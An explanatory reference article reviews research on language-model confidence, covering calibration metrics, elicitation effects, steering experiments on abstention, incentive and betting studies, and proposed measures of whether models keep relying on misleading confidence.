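# Do language models keep relying on their confidence after it has been shown to mislead?

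## What is a language model's confidence, and how can it be wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Companies turn these programs into assistants that answer questions, and some of the answers are false. Someone who cannot check an answer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. That estimate is the model's confidence. A confidence signal is any quantity in or from the model that people read as such an estimate.

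A clinic might accept a model's answers when its confidence is above 95% and send the rest to a doctor. This fails if only 60% of the accepted answers are right. Telling the model about the problem may not help, because the misleading confidence could still influence what it writes and does. To study this continued influence, or persistence, we first need to define a model's confidence and what it means for that confidence to be wrong.

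### One question, three signals

Suppose a language model is asked for the name of a hare's nest and correctly answers "form". The question comes from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions that many studies of confidence use. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) includes it as an example.

Token-probability confidence is the probability a model assigned to its answer when producing it. If the model answered "form" after assigning it a probability of 0.70, "nest" 0.10 and "burrow" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens, its confidence would be 0.70 (the numbers are invented). When an answer has several tokens, researchers combine their probabilities, often using the geometric mean so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. In a multiple-choice test, they use either the probability of the chosen letter or that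 probability divided by the total for all the permitted letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, defines both versions. Both use the first token of the reply, so neither works when the model reasons before answering.

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed models a question and their own earlier answer, then asked them to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). In another version of the prompt, they asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. For the hare, the reply might be "Highly likely". Most users can get no other signal, because most commercial systems do not expose token probabilities.

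The internal confidence representation is part of the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Kumaran and colleagues examined the activations at the line break directly after the answer, before the model had processed any request for a rating. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, they copied these activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and the answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. So the model had computed something like a confidence before the request arrived, and the stated rating depended at least partly on it.

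### Why the signals disagree

A model's stated confidence is only weakly related to the token probabilities of its answer. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations after the answer explained a further 38%. Part of the difference arises because a token probability describes a specific string of characters. If a model divides its probability between "form" and "a form", each string scores lower, although both express the same fact. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that the stated figure and the token-based figure each capture only part of the information in a richer internal state.

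In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted two linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's activations. One predicted how often the model answers a question correctly over repeated attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it states. Both probes worked in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the directions they picked out in the activations were almost at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). A model's activations can therefore contain information that an answer is probably wrong even when the model states 95% confidence. Extracting this information with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

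The signals can also diverge during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked several of them through the same dialogues. On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy stayed flat, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose on the same turns. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the fall in stated confidence was mostly limited to that model. Still, even one such case shows that "the model became less confident" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which signal fell.

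### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence can have either property without the other, so researchers use several measures.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. It is easy to read, but overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling across confidence levels. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

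ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

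The ten answers below are invented. The model states a confidence of either 95% or 85% in each answer. The "rescaled" column replaces 95% with 80% and 85% with 20%, and the "flat" column assigns 50% to every answer.

| Answer | Right? | Stated | Rescaled | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
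| 5 | no | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | yes | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 7 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| Overconfidence gap | | +0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Four of the five answers at 95% are right, an error of 15 points. Only one of the five at 85% is right, an error of 65 points. The average, 40 points, is the ECE. AUROC measures discrimination by comparing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in eight, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. The stated confidences therefore have good discrimination but very poor calibration, which rescaling fixes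 without changing their order. The flat 50% column has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing which answers to trust. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) pointed out this weakness of ECE. The stated confidences have a worse Brier score than the flat 50%, even though they contain more information.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model called EF-8B stated a probability for each of its answers, and a probe estimated another from the model's activations. The two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the stated probabilities were less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Answers that the model put at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% were right 44% of the time.

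### How the asking changes the answer

A model's measured confidence depends heavily on how researchers elicit it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on four question sets and five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B). They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Mean token-probability confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

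The prompt changed more than the scale of the token probabilities. It also changed how well they separated correct from incorrect answers, raising their AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence did not change, and its AUROC was 0.702. Whether token probabilities looked worse or better than stated confidence therefore depended on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which signal was better, by a margin that sampling error could not explain. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

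When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form of a correct TriviaQA answer than for another accepted form. Across the question sets, it was only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

Larger models show a similar weakness in stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on multiple-choice questions, without extended reasoning. Their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, with the low end barely better than chance, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities read at the moment of choice.

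Studies of feedback have the same problem. Telling a model that it was wrong adds text before its next answer, and added text can change the token probability regardless of its content. A fall in confidence after feedback is weak evidence that the model responded to being told it was wrong, unless the researchers also tested a neutral message of similar form.

### How far off models are at present

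*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent baseline. In this preregistered study, eleven models answered six sets of questions. They included GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the paper's separate results by the number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine percentage points. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may differ.

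The average doesn't show that models were overconfident on some tests and underconfident on others. On logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, mean confidence across the models was 84% and mean accuracy was 59%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, confidence was 82% and accuracy was 94%. Some individual models had larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and got 36% right, while GPT-o3 stated 82% and got 97% right.

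Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Actuarial tables supply the real probability. The models were overconfident at the one-year margin, stating 34.2% when the real probability was 9.6%, and underconfident at the twenty-year margin, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

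Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence follows difficulty only loosely, because confidence is then too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The five models marketed as reasoning models followed difficulty much better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

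### Where the confidence comes from

A model learns these probabilities during pretraining, without a programmer setting them. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If a phrase continues one way in 70% of cases, the best prediction gives that continuation a probability of 70%. This calibrates the model to the text, so it is calibrated to the facts only as far as the text is accurate.

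Companies then train the model on human preferences, rewarding the kinds of reply that people choose in comparisons. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that this step generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They attributed this to the training rewarding the model for concentrating probability on the preferred answer, regardless of how likely that answer is to be correct. They also found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could often state better-calibrated confidence than their sampled answers implied, but later comparisons of the two measures have had mixed results.

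Preference training can also affect stated confidence, since it rewards the model for sounding sure if people like an assured tone. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Miao and Ungar, citing earlier work, say that instruction tuning and preference training push stated confidence towards the top of the scale. Researchers have also looked for the internal components that inflate stated confidence, and for rewards that favour calibration instead. On either account, confidence is learned, so further training could in principle correct it.

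### Four ways to show that confidence misleads

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. Researchers may publish this finding without ever giving it to the model, as in the study by Michael and colleagues. The finding can change what users do, but the model has had no evidence to respond to. Its overconfidence on the next question therefore doesn't show whether it would keep relying on its confidence after seeing the result.

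Someone may instead state the model's record in the prompt, for instance that answers it gave with 90% confidence have been right 60% of the time. The model then only has to apply that figure. Or the context may contain the failures themselves, as when an assistant works through ten tasks and the transcript shows that six went wrong. The model then has to work out its success rate and infer that its confidence was too high. A model could adjust when given the figure but fail when it has to derive it. In both cases the weights don't change, so any improvement is likely to vanish when a new conversation starts without that text.

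Retraining a model on its errors changes its weights. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut the overconfidence gap of Llama-3-8B from 0.523 to 0.045. This shows that a developer can reduce overconfidence, but not whether the untrained model would have lowered its confidence after being told its score or after seeing its own failures. Each of those questions needs its own experiment.

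## Does confidence drive what a model does, or only what it reports?

A model can keep relying on a misleading confidence signal only if it relied on that signal in the first place, and it may not have. It could report a confidence figure whenever someone asks for one, yet decide by other means whether to answer, look something up or give way to an objection. Evidence that the figure is unreliable would then matter to the people reading it, but would give the model no reason to behave differently.

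If confidence drives a model's decisions, the model should abstain, or decline to answer, more often when its confidence is low, and changing its confidence should change how often it abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested both predictions in a four-phase experiment.

### Measuring confidence before the decision

The researchers turned SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, into a multiple-choice test. Each question offered the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a dissimilar wrong answer and an option unrelated to the subject. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". They used 1,000 questions for calibration and another 1,000 for the experiment, which they ran on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 80B and DeepSeek 671B.

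In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and then, in a separate request, asked for the model's confidence in its answer. The models did not yet have the option to abstain, so a decision about abstaining could not have shaped either figure.

The raw probabilities were much too high. The researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy on the calibration questions. This constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek.

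Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in Phase 1.

To find out what decided these abstentions, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

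Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Confidence is the calibrated token probability from Phase 1. Difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a high value means an easy question. The coefficient β_C, the decision weight of confidence, measures how strongly confidence predicts the action. With confidence as the only predictor, GPT-4o's weight was −4.87. When the chance of abstaining was near 50%, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered it by about 12 percentage points.

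The researchers also checked whether abstention depended on the topic and wording of the question, or on how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. On a common scale, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these factors, but it was still far from a complete explanation. A statistical model using only confidence had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average abstention rate.

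The fitted model also implies a threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

T₅₀ = −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty) / β_C

Gemma's threshold was about 38%, calculated from β₀ = 2.692, β_D = −0.837, β_C = −5.575 and an average difficulty of 0.66. The threshold was 67.5% for Qwen, 74% for DeepSeek and about 77% for GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o figure is less certain because the coefficients printed for its confidence-only model imply 56%. None of the prompts mentioned a threshold.

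### A poor signal that still predicts the decision

In all four models, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it helped predict which questions a model would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability, difficulty, topic and wording. This is the result closest to the question of whether models keep relying on their confidence after it has been shown to mislead.

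| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Fit, controls only | Fit, with stated | Fit, with token | Fit, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.044 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

The AUROC columns are for Phase 1 answers, and the fit columns give the pseudo-R² for predicting abstention in Phase 2. (The paper's main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token confidence. The figures here come from its side-by-side comparison of the two signals.)

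The clearest case is Gemma, whose stated confidence was barely better than chance at picking out correct answers but predicted abstention better than token probability did. Poor calibration doesn't explain this, because stated confidence still improved predictions of abstention in every model after the researchers rescaled it to match observed accuracy.

The stated number cannot have caused the abstentions, because the Phase 2 prompt didn't contain it. Something inside the model must have influenced both. The researchers looked for it in Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. A probe on these activations could predict both confidence measures, and given the activations, neither measure added much information about the other. They also trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct. After they removed what the two confidence measures already captured, its output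 predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). So they found no sign that Gemma's abstentions depended on information about correctness that the confidence measures missed.

Nobody had told the models that their stated confidence was a poor guide, so this doesn't show that they would keep relying on it after learning that. But it does show that a decision can be closely tied to a signal that isn't very reliable, which is when persistence would do harm.

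### Changing the signal directly

Phase 3 used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering requires access to those activations, so the researchers used it only on Gemma.

The researchers started with Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question, they computed a margin by subtracting the confidence in abstaining from the highest confidence in any of the four answers. They chose 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, and balanced the two groups by option number. They then subtracted the small-margin group's average activations from the large-margin group's to get a "high confidence" direction, and added this direction or its reverse while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

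Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, falling from 59.2% at the low-confidence end to 53.7% at the high-confidence end. Assuming steering did not change which of the four options Gemma would choose, about half of the extra answers it gave at the high-confidence end were right. Steering therefore greatly changed how often Gemma answered, with little effect on how well it picked the questions to answer.

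A push of this kind could change the confidence that enters the decision, or it could change the policy, the rule that converts a given confidence into answering or abstaining. The researchers used a mediation analysis and estimated that 67.1% of the effect came through confidence and 26.2% through policy. These shares are approximate because effects in a logistic model do not add up exactly.

The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis measured the change in confidence as the rise in the top answer's probability minus the rise in the abstain option's probability. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was more probable than all four answers. A change in the gap between the top answer and the abstain option is therefore almost the decision itself, so it naturally "explains" most of the effect.

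The steering direction has the same problem because it was built from that gap. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses nearly the same quantity under another name. Its margin compares the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring token that would begin an abstention, and the paper treats a positive value as a preference to commit. Under this interpretation, the researchers made Gemma more willing to answer, but it is unclear whether they made it more confident.

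Some evidence suggests that the direction reflects confidence in the answers and not simply a tendency to abstain. Gemma chose to answer all 50 questions used to derive the direction, so the comparison was not simply between answers and abstentions. The two groups of questions also differed more in average confidence in the best answer (64% and 29%) than in confidence in abstaining (12% and 27%). Confidence in Phase 1, before the abstain option existed, also predicted later abstention.

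A cleaner test would build the steering direction from Phase 1 activations, which are less likely to reflect a preference for the fifth option. The researchers chose Phase 2 because they thought a steering direction should come from the setting where it will be used. Even a Phase 1 direction might not show whether confidence drives behavior, though. Gemma's Phase 1 activations contained substantial information about later abstention beyond both confidence measures (AUROC 0.77 after controlling for them), and the researchers could not identify what it was.

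### Confidence as readiness to commit

A later two-stage experiment suggests what that information might be. A model answered a question and stated its confidence, then decided whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. Across four models that do not use extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, by contrast, predicted abstention only to the extent that they also tracked correctness.

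Stated confidence and token probability overlap, so the analysis removed the part of stated confidence that the two share. The remainder still predicted commitment, but it predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. The pattern also held in four reasoning models, on tests that included very hard open-ended questions.

The internal evidence came from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Their activations just after the answer contained information about whether they would later abstain, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. The direction that predicted this decision was almost at right angles to the one that predicted correctness. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the models abstained. Because this direction came from the confidence report, the result answers part of the objection to Phase 3.

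Telling a model that the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time corrects an estimate of accuracy. But if the 90% mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, as this account suggests, the model might learn to state a lower number and remain just as ready to answer. It might also keep stating 90% but become less ready to answer. An experiment that recorded only the stated number would miss either outcome.

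### Following an explicit threshold

Phase 4 of the earlier experiment changed the models' policy for when to answer, without manipulating their confidence. The prompt instructed the models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be right, give it if that probability was above a threshold T, and otherwise ask an all-knowing model for help. T ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

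All four models abstained more as the threshold T rose, so they responded to the rule. But their own Phase 1 confidence still helped predict whether they abstained. For GPT-4o, adding this confidence to a statistical model that contained only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

The fitted coefficients show how much weight each model gave its confidence relative to the instructed threshold. If a model followed the rule exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of threshold. It offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma, so GPT-4o gave its confidence almost twice the weight the rule called for. GPT-4o was also very cautious overall. At 80% confidence it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

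How much Gemma appeared to rely on its confidence depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, Gemma appeared to respond to its confidence on the same questions.

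### When errors become expensive

People seldom give a model a confidence threshold. They are more likely to tell it, or expect it to know, that a mistake would have serious consequences. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to that kind of information in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*

Their prompt offered one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c can expect c − (1 − c)λ points from answering. This is at least zero when

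c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if its confidence is at least 50%. A penalty of 10 raises the threshold to 91%, and a penalty of 100 raises it to 99%. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning.

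The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be wrong. Their mistake was in deciding when to answer. At penalties of 10 or more on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 67.5%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering. Its decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence 0.5% of the time.

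Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to abstain if this confidence was too low. Abstention rates hardly changed. They attribute this to a deep tendency to answer that a simple instruction cannot override.

Their prompts allow a narrower explanation. Both versions asked the model for its best answer, which discourages abstaining. Neither stated the confidence threshold for answering, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means a threshold of 91%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that stated confidence may not be the model's real estimate, and that some internal probability might fit its decisions better.

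The models would have scored much higher if they had followed their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.688 to −0.004. This doesn't show that the stated confidence was informative, because a model that refused every question would have scored 0, higher than all ten models even after the correction. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have scored −0.462, because its stated confidence was so high that following it meant answering many questions it got wrong.

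### Bets, searches and objections

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of seven models with their actions in three settings other than abstaining on a test. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and smaller open models from Meta, Google and Mistral.

In the betting experiment, the models gave a probability for each of 366 questions about future events, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate request, they saw the market's probability and had to bet from a stake of $100. A model that believes an event is 70% likely should bet on it happening if the market probability is 50%. No model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts in most cases.

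In a practice round where the event was a fair coin toss and the market price was wrong, GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the optimal bet every time, so an inability to work out the best bet is unlikely to explain the real bets. Random noise doesn't explain them either, since each model chose mostly the same sides under two different betting objectives.

However, the models' estimates may have changed before they bet, because the betting prompt showed the market price and told them to form a fresh estimate. Moving an earlier estimate part of the way towards the market price would shrink the bet without reversing it, but a fresh estimate could fall on the other side of the price and reverse the bet. The model would then be acting on its confidence at that moment, while the researchers compared the bet with its earlier estimate.

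In the search experiment, the models answered 400 TriviaQA questions and were told they could call a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions by confidence and measured how consistently searching became rarer as confidence rose, on a scale from −1 (always more common) to +1 (always rarer). Most scores were moderately positive, but those for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token-based confidence were close to zero.

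In the last experiment, each model was told that its answer was wrong and then either kept the answer or gave it up. GPT-4o was fairly consistent in being more likely to keep answers it was more confident in, with a score of 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 overall and slightly below zero on graduate-level science questions.

These scores depend on how confidence is measured. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers used token probability and +0.64 when they used the share of 100 repeated attempts that gave the same answer, although the model's behaviour was the same in both calculations. The first score implies that the model abandoned the answers it was most confident in, and the second implies that it mostly kept them. A mismatch between confidence and action may therefore mean that the researchers measured the wrong signal. Pal and colleagues accept this possibility,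 and also suggest that a model may have no single, stable confidence that it uses for every decision.

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, though this is a rough estimate because there were only seven models. Telling the three open models to hold firm on confident beliefs and be flexible on others raised consistency by an average of 0.06 or 0.12, depending on the measure, but the effect varied widely between models and tests.

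### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. The four-phase experiment tested whether a model abstains more on questions where its confidence is lower. Wang and colleagues tested whether it becomes more cautious when errors are penalized more heavily. A model could do the first but not the second if it answers whenever its confidence exceeds a low, fixed threshold.

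In the logistic model, such a dependence could go unnoticed if the threshold is low. With GPT-4o's decision weight of −4.87 and a threshold of 77%, the model has a 70% chance of abstaining at 60% confidence and a 35% chance at 90% confidence. If the threshold drops to 10% and the weight stays the same, those chances fall to 8% and 2%. Confidence still changes the odds of abstention by the same factor, but the model answers nearly every question. Abstention was nearly absent in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which is compatible with a weight of this size or with no weight at all.

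The studies also chose models and prompts that favoured different outcomes. In the four-phase experiment, the researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and they searched for a wording that would make Gemma follow the thresholds. These steps were reasonable for studying how abstention works, but they mean that the results describe models that abstained under prompts that encouraged it. Wang and colleagues kept every model and asked each for its best answer.

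The form of the incentive probably matters too. "Abstain below 90%" gives the model a number to compare with its confidence, whereas with a ten-point penalty for wrong answers it has to work out that number first. The studies also differed in answer format, since the model in the four-phase experiment gave a single digit, with abstention as one of the options, while the models that Wang and colleagues tested answered in their own words. Extended reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested also kept answering, while those in the two-stage experiment showed a clear link between stated confidence and commitment.

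GPT-4o abstained according to its confidence in the four-phase experiment and defended its more confident answers against objections, yet it usually bet against its own forecasts. Differences between models therefore cannot fully explain the mixed results. GPT-4o's confidence seems to affect some decisions substantially and others only a little. In experiments where models accept or decline paid contracts, their decisions are roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates are too high.

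Several of these explanations could be separated by an experiment that is still missing, in which the models in Wang and colleagues' study are given the 91% confidence threshold directly instead of the ten-point penalty that implies it. If they then abstained, their problem would be converting a penalty into a threshold. If they still answered everything, their stated confidence would have little influence on whether they answered. Abstention would then be useless for detecting whether they keep relying on misleading confidence, because it would stay near zero whether or not they had learned to distrust that confidence.

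## How can persistence be measured?

A test of persistence needs a measurement before the model sees evidence that its confidence misleads, another afterwards, and a standard for how much the model should have changed. Researchers would first measure the model's confidence on a set of tasks and estimate its decision weight, which is how strongly that confidence predicts whether the model attempts a task. They would then show the model that its confidence misleads, for example by reporting which attempts failed, and measure both again on new tasks. The tasks have to be new because a model that is told its answer to question 7 was wrong should drop that answer even if its confidence is usually reliable.

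Researchers also need to ask for confidence and decisions separately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* is a good template because it recorded confidence before offering the option to abstain. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead asked for both in one reply. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions, each paying $1 for working code and costing $1 for code that failed. The model wrote its estimated chance of success and then "yes" or "no" to the contract.

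For every model, a simple confidence threshold predicted most of these decisions. But a model that has just written "30%" has that number in its context when it writes the decision, so the format may explain some of the agreement. A threshold also fits well if a model accepts nearly everything, because a threshold of zero would predict almost all of its choices.

### Lower confidence, a higher threshold or less weight

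A model could respond to evidence that its confidence is misleading by lowering that confidence. It could also keep its confidence the same but raise the threshold for acting on it. Or it could give confidence less weight, so that it attempts a task it rates at 95% only slightly more often than one it rates at 75%.

The invented figures below show how often a language model would attempt an easy task and a hard one under each response. They come from the same kind of logistic model that researchers fitted to abstention. The language model starts with 95% confidence on the easy task and 75% on the hard one, a threshold of 60%, and a decision weight of 10.

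| | Attempts easy task | Attempts hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 97% | 82% |
| Confidence falls by 25 points | 73% | 27% |
| Threshold rises by 25 points | 73% | 27% |
| Decision weight falls from 10 to 2 | 67% | 57% |

Lower confidence and a higher threshold for accepting a contract produce the same choices, so researchers can tell them apart only by measuring confidence as well. For example, by the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of what it was offered, although its stated chance of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. When gains and losses are equal, the break-even rule that Wang and colleagues used puts the threshold at 50%, but the models behaved as if their threshold were higher, so a small drop in confidence could push many contracts below it.

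A threshold that rose with each failure would look much the same. The researchers fitted a separate threshold for each level of running profit rather than for each stage of the sequence, so their analysis doesn't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

How a model should respond to misleading confidence depends on what is wrong with the confidence. If it is too high but still ranks tasks well, the model should lower it or raise the threshold for acting on it, and keep using it to choose between tasks. If it doesn't separate success from failure at all, the model should stop giving it weight. A high decision weight after the model has seen the evidence is therefore a fault only if the evidence showed that confidence separates success from failure poorly.

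### Persistence share

For the level of confidence, a single number can express how much of the original error remains:

persistence share = (confidence after − true rate) / (confidence before − true rate)

The persistence share is the fraction of a model's original overconfidence that remains after it sees evidence of its true success rate. The measure was devised for this reference, so published studies do not report it. Suppose a model predicts that it will succeed on 90% of tasks, but its true rate is 50%. If it still predicts 88% after seeing the evidence, its persistence share is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.95. A share of 0 means the model has fully corrected its confidence, 1 means its confidence has not changed, and a negative share means it has overcorrected and become underconfident.

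The formula needs a clear gap at the start, since dividing by a gap of one or two points turns noise into large shares. It also assumes that the true rate is the same before and after. If feedback makes the model better or worse at the tasks, each confidence needs its own true rate. The contracts avoid one source of trouble because Barkan and colleagues fixed the success rate at 50%. They drew tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used every possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, 512 in all. (They adjusted the set for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.)

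### How far should confidence fall?

An ideal learner would not drop from 90% to 50% after a few failures, because a few failures could be bad luck. How far it should drop depends on how much evidence stood behind the 90%. Statisticians often describe such a starting belief with a Beta distribution. Beta(9, 1) treats the model as if it had already seen nine successes and one failure. After s successes in n attempts, the ideal confidence is

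(9 + s) / (10 + n)

| Attempts | Successes | Ideal confidence | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 13/18, about 72% | 0.56 |
| 40 | 20 | 29/50, or 58% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 6 | 15/18, about 83% | 0.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 11/18, about 61% | 0.28 |

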